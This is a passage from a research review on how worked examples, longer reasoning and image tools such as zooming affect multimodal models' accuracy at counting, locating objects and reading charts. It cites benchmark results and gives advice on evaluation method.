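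The model has trouble using that connection. It produces its answer from the last token of the prompt, and in the middle layers this token barely attends to the examples' answers or to the objects that explain them. Its attention to them rises sharply only in the later layers, by which point the examples' answers no longer point clearly to the right objects. In Wang and Li's account, the model works out the rule at one stage and retrieves it at another, after the information has degraded.

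They tested whether the middle-layer pattern matters by forcing the models to spread their attention evenly over the image tokens. With four examples, accuracy fell to between 45% and 52% for three of the models, about the same as with no examples. This shows that the models need to focus on particular parts of the images. But the intervention was crude, because Gemma 3 27B fell to 0%, far below its zero-shot score, so the change must have damaged more than its use of the examples.

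Wang and Li also tried to repair the problem. For each example, they found the attention pattern from its answer to its image in the layer where attention was most concentrated. They then added this pattern to the attention of the last token in the later layers:

new attention = a + λ × a*

Here a is the last token's original attention to the example's image, a* is the pattern from the middle layer, and λ sets the strength of the change. The results are then rescaled so that attention still sums to one.

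On the odd-one-out task, this repair raised accuracy by at most 1.1 points, and it didn't help Qwen2.5-VL 32B at all. If the delay were the main problem, the repair should have closed much of the gap between pictures and words. Either it doesn't restore the lost information, or the delay is only a small part of the problem. Wang and Li describe the repair as exploratory.

Their error analysis also points to a second problem. With pictures, the models more often named a colour when the examples called for a shape, or the reverse, as expected if the rule got lost. But they also more often gave the right kind of answer and still got it wrong, such as saying "square" when the odd shape was a star, which means they had applied the rule but misread the picture.

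### Learning from text first

A model may use written examples better because of the order in which it learns about text and images. In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026), Yiran Huang, Karsten Roth and colleagues trained small two-layer models on artificial data to see how the ability to use examples develops. Each example was a pair of vectors, representing two kinds of input such as text and an image, followed by a label. The model had to label a new pair by finding the example it matched.

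The models learned to do this in two steps, using two attention heads, which are parts of a layer that each direct attention in their own way:

1. A "previous-token head" copies information about each example into the position of the label that follows it.
2. An "induction head" compares the new item with these positions, finds the best match and copies its label.

If one example picture is labelled "dax" and another "perpo", the first head links each picture to its name, and the second finds the picture that resembles the new one. Disabling the first head reduced accuracy from 97% to 20%, and disabling the second reduced it to 6%.

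The researchers first trained the models on one kind of input, with 8,192 classes. When they added a second kind, 256 classes were enough for the models to learn from examples that contained both. The models had reused the circuit from the first stage instead of building another. This asymmetry between the two kinds of input reversed when the researchers trained new models on both from the start, so it depends on the order of training, not on any special property of the first kind.

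Full-size multimodal models are usually built from language models too, and Yiran Huang and colleagues found signs of the same circuit in Qwen2.5-VL 3B. Four of its five strongest previous-token heads were among the ten strongest in its text-only base model. When the researchers disabled the five strongest heads of each kind, the model's accuracy on the task with made-up names fell from 74% to 56% (guessing gives 50%). The test had only 50 questions, so the drop represents nine fewer correct answers.

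If different multimodal models inherit similar circuits from their language models, much of the difference between them may come from their vision encoders. The induction head can find the right example only if the image vectors make the match clear. In experiments with real images of handwritten characters, the more accurate the encoder was by itself, the better the full model learned from examples. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL 3B on the made-up names gave a similar result. From the start of training, the model always gave one of the names from the prompt, and training only made it better at choosing the right one.

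This mechanism suits naming better than counting. If the examples have two, zero and five clusters and the new plot has three, there is no correct answer to copy. A model with a good copying circuit could even do worse, because it might give the count from the most similar-looking example. Yiran Huang and colleagues caution that their small models are only a qualitative guide to full-size ones.

### Current frontier models

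Nearly all the models so far in this section are small or old. Haoyu Wang, Haonan Wang and colleagues (2026) report more recent results in *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning*. They tested six models with zero to three examples on photograph questions from VQAv2, IQ-style visual puzzles, and school questions in science and mathematics. The photograph questions are the closest to perception.

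| Model | Photographs, none → three | Visual puzzles, none → three | Science and maths, none → three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% → 88.5% | 37.4% → 35.7% | 57.5% → 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.8% → 85.8% | 42.4% → 46.3% | 64.4% → 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% → 89.6% | 30.4% → 33.3% | 62.2% → 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 85.8% → 89.9% | 36.3% → 37.0% | 58.8% → 69.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 86.0% → 89.7% | 32.3% → 27.2% | 46.6% → 49.0% |
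| Qwen2-VL 7B | 66.9% → 71.6% | 26.6% → 27.5% | 29.0% → 34.3% |

On photographs, all six models gained between 3.7 and 4.7 points, even though one of them started far behind the rest. This is limited evidence that the choice of model hardly matters for perception, because the test has two weaknesses. It used only 234 questions, so GPT-5.4's gain amounts to 11 more correct answers. Also, for each question, the researchers picked the most similar examples from the same validation set that the test questions came from. VQAv2 has several questions about each image, so an example could show the same photograph as the test question.

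Three random examples produced much smaller gains of 1.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the similarity of the examples. VQAv2 mixes many kinds of question, so these scores don't show whether examples help current models count or locate things.

In Haoyu Wang and colleagues' tests on the visual puzzles, the effect of examples depended on the model. Qwen3-VL 8B lost 5.1 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 3.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.9. GPT-5.4 lost 1.7 points, or about seven of the 387 puzzles, which could easily be chance. The researchers write that the benefits "vanish" on this task, but that fits only some of their results.

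The researchers also checked whether the models had found the right rule. They wrote down the rule behind each of 200 puzzles, had the models explain their reasoning, and used three other models to judge whether the explanations contained the rule. With three examples, GPT-5.4 found the rule about as often as without them (25.6% versus 23.1%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro found it slightly less often (40.3% versus 44.3%). About a third of GPT-5.4's correct answers with three examples came with a wrong rule. So a higher score with examples doesn't always mean that a model has learned the rule they illustrate.

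Models can apparently learn to use examples through training. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B to analyse each example, state a common rule and apply it to the new question. The fine-tuned model scored 24.7% on the puzzles without examples and 38.5% with three, whereas examples had made the original model worse. The training didn't clearly help on photographs, where the fine-tuned model scored 89.5% with three examples and the original scored 89.7%. The photograph questions rarely require a new rule, so there may have been little for the training to improve.

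### Learning new rules from images

Frontier models have much more trouble when they have to learn something new from the prompt. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 102 tasks that depend on material in the prompt, such as the diagrams of an altered board game or an illustrated assembly manual. The best model, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, solved 26.5% of them.

This score understates how well the models learn, because a task counts as solved only if the response meets every criterion. GPT-5.4's responses met 76.6% of the individual criteria. Much of the material is also rules and manuals rather than solved examples. Going by the percentages, only 21 of the tasks require a model to work out a pattern from examples, such as labelled leaves or a series of video frames. GPT-5.4 with reasoning solved five of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro four, Claude Opus 4.6 two and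 Kimi K2.5 none.

Chen and colleagues then investigated where GPT-5.4 went wrong. They chose a subset of tasks that they could rewrite as text without changing the problem, and replaced one part at a time.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The new case only, without teaching material | 0% |
| The original task, with all its images | 37.5% |
| The same, plus a written description of the new case | 62.5% |
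| The same, plus written versions of the new case and the teaching material | 75.0% |

The model solved none of the tasks without the teaching material. Describing the new image in words raised its score by 25 points, so it had often learned enough from the material but misread the image. Putting the teaching material into words as well added another 12.5 points. The remaining quarter of the tasks were too hard for the model even with everything written out.

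These figures are rough. They are all multiples of one-eighth, so the subset may have been very small, and the written versions were tidier than the original material. Still, the figures suggest that reading the new image can be a bigger obstacle than learning from the examples. A worked example can't help much with reading the new image, because it describes a different one.

### Training for localisation

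Some models may need fewer examples for localisation because their developers trained them to output coordinates. For example, Google documents a fixed format for Gemini's bounding boxes, whereas OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with precise localisation.

The scatterplot results partly fit this idea. Without examples, the Google models' recall for outliers averaged 27%, compared with 15% for the OpenAI models. With six examples, both groups averaged 43%. The examples may have given the OpenAI models part of what the Google models had already learned in training.

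But there are good reasons to doubt this explanation. The Google average covers only two models, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained more from the examples than most of OpenAI's models did. The OpenAI models may also have started lower because they listed outliers in plots that had none, which isn't a problem with coordinates. The difference also didn't appear for cluster centres, where GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash started equally low and gained about the same amount.

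The developers don't publish enough about their training data to answer this question. A proper test would be to train two copies of an open model that differ only in the number of localisation tasks in their training data, then compare how much the same examples improve each copy's performance.

### Room for improvement

Some models gain little from examples because they already score well without them. A model that scores 95% zero-shot can gain at most five points, and the practical limit may be lower if some reference answers are wrong or debatable. VQAv2 has ten reference answers per question because people's answers vary.

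One way to allow for this is to ask what share of a model's errors the examples removed:

share of errors removed = (score with examples − score without) / (100 − score without)

GPT-5.4 and Qwen2-VL 7B both gained 4.7 points on the photographs. But GPT-5.4 started 16.2 points below a perfect score and Qwen2-VL started 33.1 below, so the examples removed 29% of GPT-5.4's errors and only 14% of Qwen2-VL's. On the scatterplots, six examples removed 82% of GPT-4o's errors at counting clusters and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The share of errors removed isn't a perfectly fair comparison either, because the errors that a strong model still makes are probably harder to fix.

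A high starting score also leaves more room for the score to fall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could gain only eight points on the circles but could lose more than 90, so anything that made its answers less predictable was likely to lower its score. Conversely, a model may start low because the zero-shot prompt suits it badly. Almost any change to the prompt may then help, and the improvement will look like a benefit of the examples.

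But a lack of room to improve can't explain why examples didn't help GPT-4.1 nano count clusters, since it had 43 points left to gain. It also doesn't explain the differences between the models Dogan and colleagues tested. InternVL3 8B Instruct and Phi-4-Multimodal are both small, instruction-tuned models, and without examples they counted objects about equally well, at 63.4% and 64.2%. With four examples, one gained 7.6 points and the other lost 10.

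## How many examples are needed, and which ones?

No single number of examples works best for every model and task. Using only one example is risky because it makes some models worse. Several models get most of their gain from the first ten or so, but at least one kept improving up to about a thousand. The content and order of the examples can matter as much as their number.

### From one example to 64

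*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) tested 11 open models on sorting images into four categories, using examples labeled with either the categories' real names or made-up ones. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (De Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with three categories and made-up names.

| Pattern | Model and names | Accuracy |
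|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Qwen2-VL 7B, made-up | 31% with two examples, 57% with four, 72% with eight, 80% with 16 |
| Jump, then plateau | Ministral 3 3B, made-up | 34.4% with one example per category, then 77.2%, 82.4%, 84.2% and 85.4% with five |
| Sudden drop | Qwen2-VL 2B, real | 94% with none, 43% with one, 61% with two, 38% with 64 |
| Decline to nothing | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, real | 72% with none, 4% with eight, 0% with 64 |

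By the time LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy collapsed, at least 90% of its replies were not valid category names. Qwen2-VL 2B always gave a valid name, so invalid replies can't explain its drop in accuracy.

For counting, the best recent evidence comes from *TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on rows of shapes. The prompts contained no instructions, so the models had to infer the task from the examples. With 16 examples, the models averaged 67% on the two counting tasks when they saw images of the shapes, compared with 83% when the prompt listed the shapes in words. Even 16 examples evidently didn't remove the difficulty of reading the images.

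### Why one example can hurt

A single example shows a model only one possible answer. If the example plot has five clusters, the model may treat five as typical. This could be why four of the ten models in the scatterplot test counted clusters less accurately with one example than with none.

Rostami measured this kind of copying directly. Given one example, Qwen2-VL 2B repeated the example's answer 83% of the time. The four categories are equally common, so that answer should be right for about a quarter of the questions. If the model answered the remaining 17% of questions correctly, its accuracy would be 25% + 17% = 42%. Its actual accuracy was 43%, so copying can account for almost the whole drop.

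The model's tendency to repeat the latest answer explains its scores with more examples less well. It repeated that answer 35% to 42% of the time, not far above the 25% that even a perfect model would show by coincidence, yet its accuracy never returned to the zero-shot level.

Larger models may also lose accuracy when given examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% with no examples to 12% with four, then partly recovered, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Amazon models held steady. Always repeating the last example's answer would score about 25%, so something else may have contributed to the drop, such as long replies that the script couldn't match to a category. The result comes from a single run with 24 to 40 questions, so it suggests a risk but doesn't reliably measure its size.

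### Hundreds of examples

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, the largest test of many-shot prompting with images, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 examples on 14 datasets. Ten datasets were for classifying images, two for answering questions about them and two for locating objects. The researchers kept the examples separate from the test images and balanced the answers in the classification sets where possible.

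| Dataset | GPT-4o, none → best number | Gemini 1.5 Pro, none → best number |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (land use in satellite images) | 55.4% → 84.2% | 36.2% → 74.2% |
| FIVES (eye disease) | 31.7% → 37.5% | 25.8% → 55.0% |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 83.1% → 94.1% | 85.3% → 97.4% |
| DrugOOD (whether a drug binds) | 50.0% → 55.0% | 48.0% → 55.5% |

Gemini often needed many examples to make most of its gains. On EuroSAT, the first ten examples added about 7 points, and increasing the number to around 1,000 added another 31. On FIVES, 20 examples added only about 2 points of a total gain of 29, so testing no further would have suggested that examples hardly help with eye disease. Gemini also kept improving on both localisation datasets up to the largest number of examples tried.

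GPT-4o was less predictable. On many datasets, its accuracy dropped sharply with the first examples, then rose well above its zero-shot level as more were added. Two open models, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, didn't benefit from examples.

The "best number" scores are somewhat too high because Jiang and colleagues used the test results to choose the best number of examples for each dataset. DrugOOD has 200 test images and two possible answers, so the score of a model that guesses would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The best of seven independent scores from guessing would average about 4.8 points above 50%. GPT-4o's gain of 5 points is therefore no evidence that it learned anything about drugs. The gains of about 30 points on other datasets are far too large to explain this way.

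Tests on newer models have used far fewer examples, so it is unclear whether these models would also show Gemini's late gains. Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models*, tested 11 open models from the Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3 and Gemma 4 families. Most gains levelled off at eight to ten examples. However, they chose examples that resembled each test image, and the ninth most similar image probably adds less than a ninth random one would.

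### Random, balanced or similar examples

Choosing examples at random is simplest, but a small random set can easily miss an important answer. About 13% of the plots in the scatterplot test have no clusters. Six plots drawn at random have a 43% chance (0.87⁶) of including none of these, in which case no example would have the answer "0". Balancing the examples by answer prevents this.

An evaluator can also choose, for each question, the examples most similar to the new image. Software compares the images' encoder vectors and picks the examples whose vectors point in the direction closest to the new image's. In *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared this method with random selection on photographs of 200 bird species. Gemma 3 4B named 65.4% of the birds correctly with 32 similar examples, 10.0% with 32 random ones and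 10.6% with none.

Much of that gain probably comes from including the correct species name in the prompt. If all species were equally common, 32 random examples would include it only about 15% of the time. Counting clusters has only a few possible answers, so a balanced set of examples can cover them all. On OK-VQA, where the questions vary widely, using similar examples instead of random ones raised the same model's score by only 1.8 points.

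Choosing examples by similarity can also mislead the model. When Xiong and colleagues asked about a Magnolia Warbler, the most similar photographs were mostly of Myrtle Warblers, and the model answered "Myrtle Warbler". For charts, an encoder might match colours and layout instead of the number of clusters.

Martvel and colleagues therefore also tried a method that penalises repetition. After taking the most similar image, it repeatedly adds the candidate with the highest value of

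0.7 × similarity to the new image − 0.3 × highest similarity to an example already chosen.

Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.90 to the new image and 0.95 to an earlier example, while a second has similarities of 0.80 and 0.50. The first scores 0.345 and the second 0.41, so the method picks the second, which is less similar to the new image but also much less similar to the earlier example. This method produced the best result on both wound datasets, with Qwen 3.5 27B reaching 87.2% on one and 67.8% on the other.

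Comparing a model with a simple vote among the examples in its prompt, weighted towards similar ones, is a way to check whether it does more than repeat their answers. The larger models beat this vote, so they were using more than the most common answer in the prompt. Any test that picks similar examples should include this check.

### Similar images with different answers

Two nearly identical images with different answers can show a model which detail matters. Xiong and colleagues look for such pairs in four steps:

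1. The model lists the attributes of the new image that matter most for the question, such as a bird's grey breast.
2. For each attribute, the model writes a caption that changes it to another plausible value and keeps the rest.
3. The software scores each stored example by adding two similarities, one between its image and the caption and one between its question and the new question. It keeps the highest-scoring examples.
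4. It adds the examples whose images are most similar to the new one.

The final prompt has 16 examples of each kind. The "counterfactual" examples are ordinary photographs that most closely match the caption, so they may differ from the new image in other ways too.

| Model | No examples | 32 random | 32 similar | 16 similar and 16 counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.6% | 10.0% | 65.4% | 72.0% |
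| Gemma 3 12B | 30.3% | 29.3% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 7.1% | 15.8% | 72.3% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.8% | 26.3% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

On birds, the method improved the smallest Gemma model by 6.6 points but barely helped the largest Qwen model. Gemma 3 4B scored only 25.2% with counterfactual examples alone, so they work as an addition to similar examples but not as a replacement for them.

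The counterfactual images may not have caused the improvement. Gemma 3 4B also scored 72.0% on the birds when Xiong and colleagues gave it 32 similar examples and simply named the important attributes in the prompt. On OK-VQA, the full method raised Gemma's score from 26.7% to 31.3%, but most of the gain depended on matching the questions. Without question matching, three of the four models did worse than with similar images alone.

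Charts would allow a cleaner test. A program can draw a scatterplot, then redraw it with one cluster removed or one outlier moved, so that the two images differ only in the detail that changes the answer.

### Order

Models that favour the latest answer are also sensitive to the order of the examples. Rabow, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SMMILE*, tested this on 69 medical image problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the question. Putting a matching example last raised accuracy by up to 71 points. Putting one first lowered accuracy in all nine models tested, by up to 47 points.

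Rabow and colleagues suggest placing the most relevant example last. That may help in practice when relevance is known, but in a test, using the correct answer to decide the order can reveal that answer to the model. It is fairer to shuffle the examples and average the results over several orders. Order matters for text too. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites earlier research which found that reordering the examples alone could shift accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 15% either way.

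Adding more examples also raises the chance of including a bad one. Rabow and colleagues added one unrelated example to each problem, and average accuracy across nine models fell from 24.9% to 22.7%. The change for most individual models was within the margin of error, and one model improved.

They also report that accuracy often fell when a problem had more than two examples. But the number of examples varied from problem to problem, so the problems with more examples may have been harder.

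### What the examples cost

Each request has to include all the examples again, so the number of image tokens in a test is

questions × (examples + 1) × tokens per image.

The table uses GPT-6 Astra's 434 tokens per plot and one task with 1,725 plots, leaving out the text.

| Examples | Image tokens per question | Total image tokens | Full-price equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 434 | 0.75 million | 0.75 million |
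| 1 | 868 | 1.5 million | 0.8 million |
| 6 | 3,038 | 5.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 32 | 14,322 | 24.7 million | 3.1 million |
| 350 | 152,334 | 263 million | 27 million |

With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less for later requests that begin the same way. The last column uses an illustrative price for cached tokens, a tenth of the normal price, and leaves out any storage charge. At that price, caching would save 77% with six examples and 87% with 32.

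These savings require the same examples in the same order at the start of every prompt. Choosing similar examples for each question changes the start of the prompt, so most of the savings are lost. An evaluator can still keep them when testing several sets and orders by running all the questions with one set in one order before changing either. The ten sets per prompt size in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* would suit caching because all the questions in a task share them.

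Putting many questions in one request also spreads the cost of the examples. With 810 examples, Jiang and colleagues paid $1.84 per question when they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro one at a time, and about $0.04 when they asked 50 at once. But questions in the same request can affect each other's answers. Even without worked examples, batching raised Gemini's accuracy on some datasets, partly because the other images provided information about the kinds of picture in the dataset. Scores from batched and single questions are therefore not directly comparable.

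### Choosing the number

An evaluator can choose the number of examples without overstating the final score by using a development set, a group of questions kept only for such decisions:

1. Divide the data into an example pool, a development set and a test set. Keep all versions of the same data together, so that a scatterplot and its dark version never end up in different groups.
2. Draw several balanced sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples from the pool, and shuffle each one.
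3. Run the development questions with no examples and with every set. Record the average accuracy for each number, how much it varies between sets, and how often the model repeats the last example's answer.
4. Choose the smallest number whose average is within one standard error of the best.
5. Fix the number and the sets of examples, then run the test set once.

Suppose accuracy is 52% with no examples, 47% with one, 61% with two, 70% with four, 76% with eight and 77% with 16, and the standard error is 2 points. Under the rule, the evaluator would choose eight, because using 16 nearly doubles the tokens and the one-point gain could be due to chance. If accuracy were still rising clearly at 16, the evaluator should try 32 before choosing.

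The repetition rate is most useful when there are no correct answers to check against. Rostami proposes using the largest number of examples that keeps the rate below a chosen limit. The limit has to allow for correct answers that happen to match the last example's. If 57% of plots have no outliers and the last example's answer is "0", a perfect model would repeat that answer 57% of the time. A low rate doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can be wrong without copying.

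The search for examples can use more tokens than the final test. With 200 development questions and five sets for each number of examples tested, up to 16, the search needs 36,200 images, or about 15.7 million tokens at 434 per image. The final test with one set of eight examples needs about 6.7 million tokens. Including sets of 32 examples would nearly double the tokens needed for the search, so it makes sense to try the smaller numbers first.

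## How do examples compare with longer reasoning and image tools?

Most of the models in the scatterplot test answered directly, from a single view of each plot. Evaluators now usually let frontier models reason at length and often give them tools that crop, enlarge or measure the image. Unlike an example, a tool can provide a closer view of the image in question. Reported effects of such tools range from a small loss to a gain of 44 points, and few tests have compared the tools with worked examples.

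### A closer look at the same image

An example can show a model that two touching clusters count as two. But the example shows a different plot, so it adds no detail about the new one. Longer reasoning gives the model more steps for counting, comparing and checking, but every step uses the same image vectors. If the vision encoder lost a faint point, the model can't recover it by reasoning longer.

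The encoder processes a crop as a new image. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash crops a 150 × 150 pixel area from a 600-pixel plot, and the crop gets the same 16 × 16 grid of tokens as the whole plot did. Each token then covers a square 9.4 pixels wide instead of 37.5. If the model picks the square that contains an outlier and answers with the square's centre, the answer is at most 6.6 pixels off, so it always passes the 10-pixel test. Without the crop, the same method would pass about 22% of the time.

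The model also has to convert the position back to the original image's coordinates. If the crop starts at pixel (375, 75) and the tool enlarges it by a factor of four, a point at (300, 300) in the enlargement is at (375 + 300/4, 75 + 300/4), or (450, 150), in the original image. A model that skips this step will give the wrong position even if it reads the crop correctly.

Tools that run code can do more, because a program can read the exact colour of every pixel. On a clean scatterplot, a model could write a program that finds the points with little help from its own vision, so its score would partly measure programming skill.

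### Reading professional charts with a zoom tool

The data company Surge AI built the Chartography benchmark from charts people use at work, such as wind roses and survival curves. Professionals wrote the questions and set an acceptable range for each answer. The best model in the published results, GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning, scored 45%, and most others scored between about 10% and 40%.

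Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Some models generated far more tokens than others without reading the charts any better, and long responses often left an early misreading uncorrected. In one flow diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it, which enlarging the image might have revealed.

Other errors had nothing to do with small details. One task was to size a stone apron at the end of a drainage pipe for a flow below the range plotted on the chart. Engineers then use the curve's lowest plotted value, but most models extended the curve. One solved example could show this rule, which zooming in on the chart wouldn't reveal.

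0dev's *Zoom Tool Dramatically Boosts Vision Model Accuracy on Chartography Benchmark* reports that, in a demonstration by Anthropic's developers, a zoom tool raised Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 29% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13% to 44%. If these figures are right, the tool removed 62% of Fable 5's errors and 36% of Sonnet 5's. The figures are second-hand, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

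Fable 5 gained 44 points on Chartography from zooming, and GPT-4o gained a similar 45.6 points at counting clusters in scatterplots from six examples. These gains don't mean that zooming and examples are equally useful, because the tests are hard for different reasons. Chartography's charts are dense with small features, while the scatterplot prompts didn't define "cluster".

A model may also need help finding the relevant part of an image. *InSight-o3* (2025) pairs a multimodal model with a second model trained by reinforcement learning to locate an image region from a free-form description. With this helper, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 39.0% to 61.5% on O3-Bench, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 80.1% to 87.6% on V*-Bench. Errors fell by 37% and 38%, respectively.

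### More inspection, same score

A model with good tools can still misread an image. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis published results for *VIALS-AA*, a set of 161 questions about scientific images. Models can run code and inspect each image without limit. Each model attempts every question three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right.

Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64%, or 103 questions, two more than GPT-6 Astra. The scoring rule makes these scores look low. A model with an 86% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would score 64% over three independent attempts (0.86³). Kimi K3.1 Pro and Astra each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi scored only 45% because its answers varied more between attempts.

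Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls. In one question that shows how this can happen, the models had to find protein spot 22 in a gel image and read its molecular weight from a scale at the side.

| Model | What it did | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Opened the image, enlarged it four times and looked again (6 turns) | 40–50 kDa, correct |
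| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Cropped the area, measured the scale and calculated the weight (18 turns) | 40–50 kDa, correct |
| Grok 4.7 | Drew grids and guide lines and viewed 20 images (27 turns) | 50–70 kDa, wrong |

Grok seems to have measured the printed label "22" and its arrow instead of the faint spot. By Sonnet's calculation, the label is at about 53 kDa and the spot is at 48.7 kDa. All of Grok's extra checks repeated this mistake.

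Astra's enlargement gave the model many more tokens for the same detail. The original image is 412 × 409 pixels and takes 169 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The enlarged version takes 2,704 patches if the interface doesn't shrink it, so each patch covers only 8 × 8 pixels of the original.

VIALS-AA tests models only with tools, so its scores don't show how much the tools helped. Scale Labs tested models with and without tools on an earlier benchmark, VisualToolBench. Without tools, GPT-5's performance fell by 11% to 14%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's improved by 2.7%. GPT-5 also did better than OpenAI's o3 with fewer tool calls (10,212 versus 16,116). *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), as summarised by Situational Intelligence, found that models that crop and zoom use many more tokens than models that answer directly, but often do only slightly better, or worse.

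### Tools work better with more reasoning

The results may be mixed partly because a model has to reason well to use its tools well. *Visual Harnesses Are Compositional Generalizers*, an October 2026 study from Prime Intellect's research residency, tested this with tools for cropping, enlarging and measuring. The questions came from a set of 2,000 that Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues chose for visual variety in *WorldBench*. A Chinese-language report by 杨 (2026), *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架*, gives the study's main results.

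The study measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@8, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in eight attempts. For four open Qwen models with 4 to 397 billion weights, the tools clearly raised pass@8, but pass@1 stayed the same or fell slightly.

Image tools improved GPT-6 Luna's pass@1 and pass@8 scores when its reasoning was set to medium or higher. At the highest setting, the tools raised pass@1 from 57.1% to 63.5% and pass@8 from 75.4% to 82.4%. Luna also called the tools more often at higher settings. Without enough reasoning, a model may crop the wrong area or fail to use what the crop shows.

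The study interprets the higher pass@8 as a sign that tools let models solve new kinds of problems, but more varied answers could explain part of the increase. If a model always gets one question right and another wrong, its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. If tools make it right half the time on each question, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@8 rises to 99.6%. On questions with few plausible answers, some of the increase could also come from lucky guesses. Luna's higher pass@1 is therefore better evidence that tools help.

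### Drawing on the image

Some systems let a model draw on an image as well as crop it, as a person might tick off objects while counting. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps on 1,200 problems, ranging from geometry to questions about the number and position of objects in 3D scenes. The test excluded problems that a model could usually solve from a written description of the image.

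Each model ran in four settings: reasoning in text only, planning edits to the image without seeing them carried out, receiving the edited images, and receiving deliberately wrong edits that looked natural.

| Model | Text only | Planned edits | Edited images | Wrong edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
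| Qwen3-VL 32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

No setting was best for every model. Edited images gave the best results only for o3, where they beat text-only reasoning by three of the 1,200 problems. GPT-5.5 did much worse with edited images, and its accuracy on geometry fell from 81% to 46%. Bad images can't explain the whole loss, because accuracy fell by 21 of those 35 points when the model planned edits but didn't see the edited images. Having to plan each edit in a set format may have disrupted reasoning that otherwise worked well.

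The models did use the edited images, since replacing correct edits with wrong ones lowered accuracy by an average of about 14 points on the two sets of 3D problems. Yan and colleagues found that the models usually chose a relevant edit, and that the clearest weakness was the program that carried it out, which often failed to draw what the model requested. These results therefore provide little evidence about simple crops, which a program can perform exactly.

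### Better instructions without examples

Two studies from 2025 changed the instructions for reading charts and reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether prompting matters. Neither used worked examples.

Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025), in *Charts-of-Thought*, gave three models a test of 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 types of chart. They redrew the charts with new data, because GPT-4.5 seemed to have memorised some of the originals. A plain prompt asked for the best answer. The structured prompt told the model to work in four steps:

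1. List the values on the axes and put all the data in a table.
2. Sort the table.
3. Check every value against the chart and correct mistakes.
4. Answer from the table alone, writing out each comparison.

Averaged over three runs, the structured prompt raised GPT-4.5 from 65% to 79%, Gemini 2.0 Pro from 81% to 88% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 84% to 95%. The gains are 14, 8 and 11 points. (The paper's headline figures of 21.8%, 9.4% and 13.5% are relative increases.)

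One question asked the models to count the months in which coffee was cheaper than in December 2014. The correct answer was 12. Gemini and Claude both answered 9 with the plain prompt and 12 with the structured prompt. GPT-4.5 answered 5 and then 11, which wasn't one of the options.

It is unclear which part of the prompt produced the gain. The plain prompt didn't ask the model to write out its reasoning, so some of the gain may come from that alone. Das and colleagues report that removing the table lowered accuracy by 18% and that the checking step added 14%, but these figures come from trials during the prompt's development. The fourth step also tells the model how to handle "less than" and "greater than" questions, which gives it some of the guidance an example would. A 2026 model that reasons at length may make such a table without being told to, so the gain could be smaller now.

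Yang and Chen (2025), in *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, found that the model mattered far more than the prompt. They ran GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which stood in for the retired GPT-4V, five times on each of 107 chart questions. The three prompts were the question with general instructions, the question alone, and the question with GPT-5's description of the chart's appearance. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by about 20 to 40 points, while the differences between prompts were small and inconsistent.

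Yang and Chen's choice of questions limits both parts of this conclusion. They used only questions that GPT-4V had got wrong in every earlier trial, and favoured those that other models also found hard. GPT-4V's score on this set is therefore zero by design, and no other model can score lower. In a new run, GPT-4V would probably have got a few right, because some of its errors would have been due to chance. GPT-4o may share many of GPT-4V's weaknesses, in which case the selection also lowered its score relative to GPT-5's. The selection also excluded questions that GPT-4V sometimes got right, and a better prompt may help most on these.

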